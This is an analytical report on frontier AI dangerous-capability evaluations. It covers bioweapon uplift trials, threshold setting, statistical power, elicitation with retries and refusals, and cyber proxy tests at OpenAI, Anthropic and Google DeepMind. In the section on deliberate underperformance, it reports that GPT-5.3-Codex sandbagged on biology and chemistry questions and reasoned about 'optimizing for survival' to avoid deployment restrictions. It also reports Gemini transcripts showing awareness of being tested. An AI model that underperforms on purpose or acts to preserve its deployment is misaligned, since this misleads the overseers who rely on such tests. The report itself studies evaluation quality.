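OpenAI tested whether the uplift was distinguishable from zero, but a safety decision depends more on whether the uplift could be large enough to be dangerous. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) draws a similar distinction between detecting a difference between two models and estimating an upper limit on how often one model causes harm.

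To test whether a model is safe, a developer would state a harmful level of uplift before the trial and assume that the model reaches it. It would call the model safe only if the data contradicted that assumption. To check this, it would calculate the upper confidence limit, which is the highest uplift reasonably consistent with the results, and see whether it was below the harmful level. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, or an equivalence test when there are limits on both sides.

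The experts' gain in accuracy was statistically significant before correction for multiple tests but not after. If the correction was for about 25 to 50 tests, the upper 95% limit on their uplift was between 1.3 and 1.8 points. The trial would therefore have shown that GPT-4 was safe if OpenAI had set the harmful level of uplift at 2 points, but not if it had set it at 1 point.

With this kind of test, a small trial no longer favours the developer, because having fewer participants raises the upper limit and makes it harder to show that the model is safe. If scores had a standard deviation of 1.9 points and the true uplift was zero, a developer would need about 45 people in each arm for an 80% chance of ruling out an uplift of 1 point. If the true uplift was half a point, it would need about 180 in each arm. There is also no need for a Bonferroni correction if the model has to pass on every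 outcome, since each extra test makes a mistaken finding of safety less likely.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend making trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of safety concern, reporting results with and without corrections, and using equivalence tests to support any claim of safety. Their example of an effect of concern is a fivefold improvement in performance. That threshold would not have worked for OpenAI's trial, because a group that averages more than 2 on a 10-point scale without the model cannot improve fivefold.

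Setting the harmful level also takes judgement. OpenAI wrote that it did not know how much extra access to information would be dangerous, and a developer that chose the level after seeing the scores could choose one that its model passed. Amazon set a level in advance for a much larger study of plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The study counted uplift as material only if it was at least 10% of the scoring range. On OpenAI's accuracy scale, that would be 0.9 points, just above the experts' uplift of 0.88. To avoid mistaking noise for real improvement, the study also required uplift to be significant after a Bonferroni correction, both for people who planned with the model from the start and for people who used it to revise an earlier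 plan. But under this rule, as in OpenAI's 2024 trial, a large but uncertain uplift does not count as material.

### OpenAI's later position

OpenAI changed the trial design for its next major model, GPT-4o. It randomly assigned experts and novices to use the internet, the ordinary model or a research version that did not refuse requests, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). Experts and students had used different versions of the model in the earlier trial, and the new design removed that mismatch. OpenAI reported the results as pass rates.

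OpenAI also graded models' answers to questions on the same five stages, with no human participants. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it wrote that its models and several competitors' models all seemed able to synthesise relevant information at every stage. Such a test has no internet-only group for comparison, so it cannot measure uplift.

By mid-2025 OpenAI expected its models to become dangerous in biology. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that some successors to its o3 model would probably reach the High threshold (Fortune, 2025). In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, the company rejected waiting for a biological threat to occur before deciding which safeguards were sufficient. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High capability in biology as a precaution.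 It has treated its leading models that way since.

This change does not show that the 2024 conclusion about GPT-4 was wrong, because the later models were much more capable. But OpenAI had also shifted the burden of proof by applying stronger safeguards before it had shown they were necessary.

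## Anthropic's trials of help with biological weapons

Anthropic also runs trials in which some people write a plan with a model's help and others write one without it, but it judges the results by a different rule from OpenAI's. It divides the average score of the people who had the model by the average score of those who did not, and compares this ratio with a threshold. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven leading developers and listed such a trial only for Anthropic. (OpenAI's trials, from 2024, were of older models.)

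Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes trials in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans with a detailed rubric. Anthropic decided that the risk would be acceptable if the groups with Claude scored at most 2.8 times as high as the control group, and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk.

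Anthropic used the trial in deciding whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use such a weapon. If it could, the company's policy required stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The table also includes results from Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model it released three months earlier and judged by the same two limits.

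| Model | Participants | Score without model | Score with model | Ratio | Did it need ASL-3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Outside recruits | 24% | 50% | 2.1 | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic staff | 27% | 57% | 2.1 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 to 10 per group | 25% | 42% | 1.7 | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | 8 to 10 per group | 25% | 63% | 2.5 | Anthropic could not rule it out |

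### A ratio with a ceiling

The ratio depends on the control group as well as the model. An assisted score of 50% is 2.5 times a control score of 20%, but only 1.7 times a control score of 30%. Choices that raise the control group's score, such as recruiting better-qualified people or allowing more time, can therefore lower the measured uplift of the same model.

The control score also limits the ratio, because nobody can score more than 100%. If the control group averages c, the ratio cannot exceed 1/c. Opus 4's control group averaged 25%, so the ratio would have been 4.0 if everyone with the model had written a perfect plan. The maximums in the two trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 4.2 and 3.7, so no model could have reached a ratio of 5 in any of these trials. The lower limit of 2.8 was attainable, and in the Opus 4 trial it would have required an average score of 70%.

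For Opus 4, Anthropic also gave an alternative to the ratio of 5, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had pre-registered an average assisted score of 80% as a sign of the dangerous capability. If raw uplift meant the average assisted score, a model could have reached the threshold, and 80% would have been 3.2 times the control score of 25%. If it meant the difference between the two groups' scores, this threshold was also impossible to reach, because the difference could not exceed 75 points.

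The limits of 2.8 and 5 came from Anthropic's analysis of uplift in the real world, where the obvious comparison is between people's chances of success. If one unaided novice in 100 succeeded, the ratio could go as high as 100. A grading rubric gives partial credit, which raises the control group's score and lowers the maximum ratio. Every participant in the Opus 4 trial made critical errors, yet the control group still averaged 25%. If 15 of those points rewarded general background that anyone could find online, removing them from both groups' scores would leave 48 points for the aided group and 10 for the control group, a ratio of 4.8 from the same plans.

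Anthropic called its use of the real-world limits conservative, because a written trial leaves out obstacles such as laboratory skill and access to materials. This is a fair point, since writing a good plan is probably easier than carrying one out. But partial credit and the ceiling both push the ratio down, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

The groups were also small. Anthropic reported a spread of 13 points around both the control score and the Opus 4 score. If those figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% range for Opus 4's ratio is about 1.7 to 3.6, so the trial could not show whether the ratio was above or below 2.8.

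### "We cannot rule it out"

In February 2025 Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. In May, Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below 2.8, so Anthropic would have cleared the model if it had applied the limits literally. Instead, it judged the result too close to 2.8 to rule the capability out. It released the model with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without concluding that the model had passed the threshold.

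Other tests supported this caution. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one automated virology test, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of the capability. Outside experts also reported substantially more risk in some parts of the process.

Anthropic required evidence that its models were safe, so a small or noisy trial counted against the company, as in a non-inferiority test, and gave it a reason to pay for a better one. Its decision on Opus 4 is also evidence against a simple account of bias, because Anthropic set aside its own numerical limit even though doing so cost it more.

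The developer still decides which results are reassuring enough. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 based partly on a trial of an earlier version of the model, which it thought was probably less capable than the released version. It planned more testing but did not expect its conclusion to change.

Deloitte also updated its grading rubric between the two rounds, and the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 2.1 to 1.53. Anthropic did not explain the update in its account of the trial. If the old rubric had raised Opus 4's ratio in the same proportion, the ratio would have been about 3.5, well above the lower limit.

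A commenter on the forum thread *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* asked why Anthropic put such precise thresholds in the system card when its policy left the threshold undefined. Outsiders learn about a threshold in the system card at the same time as the result, so they have to trust that the developer set it before knowing the result. They wouldn't have to if the threshold were in the policy, because it would be public before the test.

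Anthropic's early work on safeguards made its decision on Opus 4 easier. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it wrote that its next model might well need ASL-3 safeguards and that it had already made significant progress on them. A developer that had not started this work would have had more to lose by admitting that it could not rule out the danger.

Once the safeguards exist, a developer has little reason to understate the capability that triggered them, which Anthropic now calls CB-1. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) that it was hard to be fully confident whether a model had passed the CB-1 threshold, but it applied the protections anyway. It did the same for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5. The incentive to underestimate then applies mainly to the next threshold, which would require further safeguards.

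### The same problem at the next threshold

The next threshold, originally called CBRN-4 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. To test for this, Anthropic asked PhD-level experts to write a detailed virology protocol with or without a model. Under Deloitte's rubric, each protocol received a score and a count of critical failures, of which there could be up to 18.

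Anthropic first set out its thresholds for this trial in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports another round and a second trial, on creative biology. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported experts' ratings of the model's help but had no comparison group working without the model.

| Model and test | Participants | Score without model | Score with model | Ratio | Threshold for concern | Result |
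|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, virology | PhD-level experts, number not stated | 34% (calculated from the ratio) | 67% | 1.97 | Ratio above 2, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures | 5.8 failures, not reached |
| Opus 4.6, virology | PhD-level experts, number not stated | No figure in the text | 52% | No figure in the text | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures | 6.6 failures, not reached |
| Opus 4.6, creative biology | 20 PhDs in two groups | No figure in the text | No figure in the text | About 2 | Significant difference, with some participants fully succeeding | No plan that graders broadly expected to work |
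| Mythos 5.1, expert ratings | Panels of specialists | No such group | Median 2 out of 4 for biology | None | Model can replace a world-leading specialist | Not reached |

Opus 4.5's ratio was 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. It would have reached 2 if the control group had scored half a percentage point lower or the group with the model had scored one point higher, a difference too small for a trial of this kind to detect. Anthropic had described the thresholds as signals of increasing capability, not as proof that a model had reached CBRN-4. It also called them highly conservative, because even one critical failure would probably make a protocol unusable, and warned that it might change them.

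For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the limit on average critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8, which made it harder for a model to cause concern. Anthropic said it made the change after further analysis and consultation with experts, and that the new figure better represented the obstacles people face when they try to turn a written protocol into laboratory work. It did not mention the ratio of 2 in its account of the new threshold.

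The explanation is coherent, since protocols that average 4.5 failures are far from working if one failure is enough to ruin them. The change did not affect the verdict on Opus 4.6, which had too many failures to reach either limit. But it would have mattered for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of that model's system card, people who used it averaged 4.3 critical failures. Average scores ranged from 27% for the control group to 68% for the best-scoring use of the model, a ratio of 2.5. Both results would have crossed the limits that Anthropic had registered for Opus 4.5.

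Comparisons between the rounds are also unreliable. Participants had two days in the Opus 4 round, four in the Opus 4.5 round and three in the Opus 4.6 round. With the extra time, the control score rose from about 27% in the Opus 4 round to 34% in the Opus 4.5 round, which lowered the highest possible ratio from 3.7 to 2.9. For this reason, Anthropic compared each model with its own control group. The Opus 4.5 system card gives that model's group a score of 67% with 5.8 failures, but the Opus 4.6 card gives the same group 61% with 5.6 failures, and the difference is unexplained.

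In the creative biology trial, Anthropic would be concerned only if the difference between the groups was statistically significant, a rule that favours the developer when each group has only about ten people. Anthropic also required full success, and this second condition decided the outcome because no participant fully succeeded.

By this point Anthropic's automated tests for CBRN-4 were largely saturated. At the previous threshold, being unable to rule out the capability had been enough to trigger stronger safeguards. This time Anthropic relied on the two trials and expert opinion to conclude that the model did not need stronger safeguards, though it acknowledged that the margin was narrowing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with releasing the model under ASL-3 but wrote that Anthropic's process "is breaking down".

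### A narrower definition

In 2026 Anthropic replaced CBRN-4 with the CB-2 threshold, for novel chemical and biological weapons, and then reworded it. CB-2 originally covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Under the new wording, a model must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company policies, notes that Anthropic called the rewording a clarification and not a change of substance.

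The difference became important in June 2026 with Claude Mythos 5. In the system card, Anthropic judged that the model did not reach CB-2, though this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also believed that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. Under the earlier wording, that belief alone would have come close to meeting the threshold. According to The Next Web, Anthropic took a similar position on its models in general in its August 2026 risk report, saying that they may provide significant uplift to the relevant actors but do not meet the new threshold.

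The new definition, which asks whether a model can replace a rare specialist, is more specific than "significantly help", which a good search engine might satisfy. For a novel weapon, the shortage of such specialists may well be the main barrier. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepted this as a reasonable main scenario but worried about looking only at that one. A model could also make a weapon more likely by speeding up a team that already has its specialists. He also expected that the developer would modify a threshold if a model technically crossed it in a way that seemed harmless.

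Lowering the failure limit, leaving out the ratio of 2 and rewording CB-2 all made it harder for a model to reach a threshold. If these changes were equally likely to make it easier or harder, all three would make it harder one time in eight, so the pattern is weak evidence of bias. The practical effect was also smaller than the new wording suggests, because Anthropic restricted access to advanced biology capabilities in Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 even though it had concluded that neither model reached CB-2.

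Some evidence suggests that Mythos 5.1 may be fairly close to the new threshold. In one exercise, five biologists worked in teams with AI experts on a defensive research problem. Two of the teams had biologists who specialised in the subject and three did not. The specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best non-specialist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the non-specialists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario.

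However, the CB-2 definition refers to the few world-leading experts rather than to ordinary specialists, and the specialists still noticed technical problems that the model missed. Anthropic based its verdict on weaknesses such as these, along with poor strategic judgement, few new ideas and mistakes that only an expert would catch. No expert rated the model at the level of a world-leading specialist. But the experts disagreed. Two of the three who rated its help with chemistry considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it zero out of four.

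The outside assessment *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed that the model probably does not reach CB-2, but criticised how much the conclusion depended on subjective ratings from perhaps fewer than ten experts. It also suggested that one automated test may have underestimated the model, because the humans it was compared with had an estimated 2 to 10 times more resources. Its strongest objection was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of this part of its assessment, although it had given outsiders access to the model to examine other kinds of risk.

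### From written plans to laboratory work

Like OpenAI's 2024 trial, all of these trials measure only what people can write. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) asked whether such tests measure the danger itself.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small laboratory trial the company ran in 2024. Eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude. It concluded that the trial was too small to reveal much about uplift, and that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than many experts had suggested. It also announced that it was helping to fund a larger study.

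In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published the 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS cites. Novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks with or without mid-2025 AI models. Four of the 77 participants with a model (5.2%) completed the whole series, compared with five of the 76 without one (6.6%).

In this trial, 6.6% of the control group completed the series, so the ratio could have been as high as 15 and was not limited by the ceiling that affected Anthropic's ratios. But only nine people in total completed the series, which made the estimate imprecise. The observed ratio was 0.8, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to about 3. A fivefold uplift would have meant about 25 successes in the group with a model instead of four, so the trial is strong evidence against an effect that large. It is too imprecise to show whether the uplift was below Anthropic's lower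 limit of 2.8.

Hong and colleagues also estimated the effect on a typical single task, where there were more successes to compare. People with a model were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a reduced chance of success, no effect, and an uplift large enough to matter. Small gains on single tasks can multiply. If a model made success at each of a project's four stages 1.4 times as likely, the whole project would be 3.8 times as likely to succeed (1.4^4). The completion figures show no sign of this, but nine successes are too few to reveal it unless the effect was large.

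The laboratory result is consistent with the written trial of Opus 4, because a true uplift of 2.5 is near the top of both plausible ranges. But it suggests that a ratio of written scores is a poor guide to practical success, and that mid-2025 models probably helped novices less in the laboratory than on paper. Anthropic's precaution may have been stricter than the actual danger from those models required.

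The laboratory trial is much weaker evidence about later models. In Anthropic's virology trials, the average number of critical failures fell from 8.4 with Opus 4 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview. The laboratory trial's participants were also novices, so their results have little bearing on CB-2, which concerns well-resourced teams. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public.

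## Weak testing in the 2025 capability reports

Trials with human participants are slow and expensive, so developers rely mostly on tests that a model takes alone, such as quizzes, simulated break-ins and programming tasks. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website on AI companies' safety practices, reviewed how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported such tests. He argued that the companies did not explain why their models' scores, which were often high, still indicated safety, and that they tested too weakly to find out what the models could do.

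Weak testing lowers the estimate of a dangerous capability, however well the developer explains it. A missing explanation is a separate problem, because it prevents readers from checking a conclusion but doesn't make the conclusion wrong.

### High scores without an explanation

One of Stein-Perlman's examples was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google launched in March 2025. A model would reach DeepMind's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it could "significantly assist" an actor with few resources, substantially increasing their ability to cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reported that the model gave accurate and detailed answers that could lower barriers at several stages of an attack. The company still judged it to be below the threshold because it did not "consistently or completely" enable progress through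 key bottleneck stages.

This reason sets a higher bar than the threshold does, because a model that got a novice past a bottleneck only half the time would be inconsistent but could still be a significant help. DeepMind also noted that users could already get much of the same material from Gemini 2.0. But its footnote defines the increase in risk by comparison with using no generative AI, so an earlier model's abilities should not lower the new model's assessed risk.

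DeepMind had experts judge the model's answers to open-ended questions and also gave it multiple-choice quizzes. According to Stein-Perlman, DeepMind published scores only for six quizzes, without human scores for comparison. DeepMind uses the quizzes to rule out dangerous capabilities, which high scores could not do. The verdict therefore depended on the experts' judgement, and DeepMind did not state what result would have changed the verdict.

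Stein-Perlman described a similar gap in OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. By his account, o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four tests and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI called it nearly saturated. OpenAI did not explain why these scores put o3 below the threshold.

He also called the thresholds in Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 absurd. The criticism was fair for the upper threshold on the ratio, which no model could have reached, but not for the lower one.

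He criticized DeepMind's cybersecurity tests less harshly. He accepted that the scores were low enough to suggest safety and objected only that DeepMind had not disclosed its thresholds. Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved 4 of 12 hard challenges, and DeepMind volunteered that the model had reached an alert threshold, an early warning that later models might become dangerous.

### Tools and retries

A model can fail a test because of problems that a determined user would soon fix. It may lack a necessary tool, give up too early or put a correct answer in the wrong format. Stein-Perlman cites a set of cybersecurity tests on which a Meta model's success rate rose from 5% to 100% when other researchers improved the elicitation. He adds that the model was not dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was correct even though its tests did not support it.

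His other comparison uses part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take human experts several hours. Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests, but had scored 0.51 in METR's. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in Anthropic's tests. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was therefore ten times the difference between the two models' scores in Anthropic's tests, although Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's.

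The effect of retries is easier to calculate. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of failing 12 times in a row is 0.9^12, or about 28%. It therefore has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 12 attempts | At least one success in 75 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 53% |
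| 10% | 72% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 99% | almost 100% |

The calculation applies to a single task. An average of 10% across many tasks could mean that the model has a 10% chance of solving each one, in which case 12 attempts per task would raise its score to 72%. It could also mean that the model always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, so retries would change nothing. If a developer reports only the single-attempt average, readers can't tell which is true.

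Counting the best attempt makes sense if the user can tell which attempt worked. DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses this reasoning for RE-Bench, taking the best of 16 attempts on tasks where the model can see its own score and the average on a task where the score is hidden. A hacker usually knows when a break-in has succeeded, but someone following a biological protocol may need weeks of laboratory work to find out that it was wrong. Failed attempts can also alert defenders, so a developer may reasonably want to know how often a model succeeds on its first attempt.

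Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts, because it expected that a model with a 10% success rate could easily be improved. According to Stein-Perlman, it later allowed only one attempt on AI research tasks, as OpenAI did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) still reports a single attempt for a test based on 20 research and engineering problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. For hacking challenges, OpenAI counted the best of 12 attempts.

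This choice can greatly change DeepMind's scores. Stein-Perlman reports that DeepMind first gave Gemini 2.5 Pro about 0.15 on RE-Bench, then recalculated the score to allow multiple attempts and got about 0.72, almost five times as high. The model card of May 2025 gives 0.73, where 1 is the score of a solution written by a human expert. Even so, the verdict stayed the same, because DeepMind had set its alert threshold above human performance. It expected AI systems to find these short, self-contained tasks especially easy.

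The same model card gives some evidence about motive. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that companies use to promote their models, Google generated several solutions and had the model choose among them. In the first safety score for AI research, the model had one attempt. A company that tried harder when a high score helped sales would produce this pattern. But most of the other product scores in the card also used single attempts, and DeepMind itself corrected the safety score, which made the model look more dangerous.

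Stein-Perlman called his examples of poor elicitation cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. The examples show that weak testing can produce large errors, but not how often it does.

### Refusals

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. If a tester marks each refusal as a wrong answer, the score measures the model's willingness to help as well as its ability. Users can sometimes get around this training with clever prompts, and someone who stole the model could retrain it to comply. To estimate the model's capability, a developer therefore needs a version that does not refuse, or a way to correct for the refusals.

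Correcting for refusals can change a score substantially. If a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and correctly answers 50 of the other 70, it scores 50% when refusals count as failures, 71% when they are excluded, and 80% when they count as successes.

OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, to avoid underestimating the model. On one biology test, GPT-5.2-thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, compared with 8.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI used these refusals to explain an apparent dip in GPT-5.2-thinking's published score, which suggests that it counts refusals as failures in its charts.

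OpenAI chose to adopt this rule, which works against its own interest. The rule probably overstates a model's ability, because the model would have got some of the refused questions wrong. For now it has little consequence for OpenAI in biology, where the company already treats its leading models as High capability, but it could matter at the Critical threshold.

### Deliberate underperformance

Models sometimes underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, evaluated a nearly final version of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI reports that Apollo found the model sometimes sandbagged on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when its instructions gave it no goal that would explain this. In some cases the model's written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

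Sandbagging lowers the estimate even if the developer makes every choice fairly. A deliberately wrong answer looks like an honest mistake, so counting refusals as successes does not correct for it. Better tools don't help, and retries help only if the model sometimes tries its best. The problem is most serious for rule-out tests, where the model's failure is the evidence of safety. OpenAI does not report how often sandbagging occurs, so readers cannot adjust the scores.

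A model that sandbags only when it matters must be able to recognise that it is being tested. Google DeepMind searched Gemini 3 Pro's transcripts for signs of test awareness and sandbagging. It found a number of cases in which the model's reasoning showed clear awareness of an artificial environment, but none of sandbagging. This is somewhat reassuring, though such a search works best when a model writes down what it is doing.

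### The case for limited testing

Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, which critics said broke its public commitments. After the first model card appeared, Google said it would publish a more complete report "once per model family", according to Fortune. When Google updated the model in May, it repeated some of the cybersecurity tests but not the biology tests, because it was confident from the March version's results that the update was unlikely to be dangerous.

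DeepMind's justification is that it sets alert thresholds well below the dangerous level and tests at regular intervals. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next round will reach the dangerous level. This saves a lot of testing, but the gap between the two levels has to cover both the progress between rounds and any ability the tests miss.

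Suppose the dangerous level is 80 points, the alert threshold is 60, and models improve by 10 points between rounds. The 20-point gap is large enough if the tests underestimate ability by no more than 10 points. If they underestimate it by 25, a model that scores 59 has already passed the dangerous level. Outsiders cannot check whether DeepMind's gap is wide enough, because they don't know its size or how much the tests underestimate ability.

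DeepMind accepts in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that outsiders may put much more effort into eliciting dangerous capabilities than it does, and says its tests must therefore be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it does not expect anyone to try significantly harder, so it also uses evidence of how much AI has sped up its own work. This is reasonable, since a company that wants faster research has a strong incentive to get the most from its models.

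More realistic assessments are also difficult. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that detailed scenarios connect a model's abilities to actual harm but are hard to define and evaluate. Estimating the risk itself would be more direct, but the likelihood and severity of future harm are too uncertain to estimate reliably. For developers whose models are well behind the most advanced ones, METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* recommends starting with cheap preliminary tests. That makes sense for a model far from any threshold, but less so for one that already matches human experts.

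Developers also have good reason to keep test questions secret, because a model trained on them would get misleading scores. But publishing the score that would change their verdict would not reveal any questions. Stein-Perlman accepted that better elicitation would take substantial resources, but said that explaining the results "should be easy".

Google has publicly stated the conclusion without that explanation. In Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), Helen King, DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said the company would not launch a model that reached a critical level without appropriate safeguards. She said none had reached that level, citing the company's own evaluations.

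### What changed in later reports

Google DeepMind answered much of the criticism about elicitation in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro. It disclosed that the model had 75 attempts at each cybersecurity challenge, more steps per attempt than earlier models, and additional tools, including web search. It also checked samples of transcripts for failures unrelated to ability, such as those caused by faulty tools or errors in the test environment. The model found an unintended shortcut on two challenges, but DeepMind counted both as solved because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly.

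Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and again reached the alert threshold. DeepMind cleared the model partly because it completed none of 13 new challenges that simulated whole attacks. That result is weak evidence of safety, because the threshold concerns how much a model helps an attacker, and a model can help a lot without completing an attack alone.

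DeepMind also changed its biology assessment. It could not at first rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, had reached the threshold, though it later concluded that the model had not. It then revised its framework to focus on expected real-world harm. Deep Think had reached the old alert threshold, but Gemini 3 Pro fell below the new one, even though it did no worse on the biology quizzes that DeepMind discussed. The new standard may measure danger better, and DeepMind kept its safeguards in place, but the revision also made the newer model look further from the threshold than the older one.

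DeepMind's verdicts remain hard to check. The table adds the results from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a model card from February 2026.

| Model | Answers on biological and similar weapons | Reason for clearing it | RE-Bench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Accurate and detailed | Did not consistently or completely enable key stages | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Accurate and occasionally actionable | Generally not novel, complete or detailed enough | 1.04 |
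| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Highly accurate and actionable | Still not novel, complete or detailed enough at critical stages | 1.27 |

The answers became more useful from one model to the next, but DeepMind has not specified how complete they would have to be to reach the threshold. On RE-Bench, the average score is now higher than that of the human solutions but still below the alert threshold, so readers know that the threshold is above 1.27, but not by how much.

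Other developers have also published more detail. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes methods and results for tests of weapons-related knowledge, cybersecurity and manipulation. For one of its biology tests, OpenAI gives a threshold of 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs. It had also set thresholds on three cybersecurity tests, and it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability once the model passed all three.

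## OpenAI's ruling on GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026, it had to judge whether the model could carry out serious cyberattacks and whether it could work toward a goal for a long time without human help, an ability called long-range autonomy. OpenAI could not measure either ability well and had no firm proof that the model had them. It assumed that the model might be capable of serious cyberattacks and added safeguards against misuse. It did not make the same assumption about autonomy, so it concluded that it did not need a further set of safeguards.

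### Three proxies for cyberattacks

In OpenAI's framework, a model has High cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the search for useful security flaws and ways to exploit them. OpenAI examined past incidents that caused severe harm by either route and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It chose one test as a proxy for each skill.

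| Test | What the model has to do | What counts as success | Limits that OpenAI acknowledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag challenges | Solve professional-level hacking puzzles by retrieving a hidden string | One success in 12 attempts | Isolated skills and scripted attack paths |
| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing their source code | Average success rate over three attempts | Web applications only |
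| Cyber Range | Carry out a multi-step attack on an emulated network | One success in 16 attempts | No active defenders, and less clutter than a real network |

Because of these limits, OpenAI calls excellent results on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so a weaker result on any one of them is enough to rule High out.

The limits also cast doubt on whether all three results are necessary. OpenAI says flaws in web applications matter less broadly than flaws in operating systems. A model that was mediocre at attacking websites but excellent at attacking operating systems could fail CVE-Bench, and OpenAI would then rule out a capability the model had.

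GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was less cautious in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling it the company's first model that "hits" High for cybersecurity.

### A difference of three points

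Two months earlier, OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. The company wrote in that model's system card that even occasional mistakes, if they formed a pattern, were incompatible with large-scale attacks.

GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex did equally well on the capture-the-flag challenges. On CVE-Bench they scored 87% and 90%, which OpenAI described as comparable. They differed clearly on the Cyber Range, where GPT-5.2-Codex scored 53% and GPT-5.3-Codex 80%.

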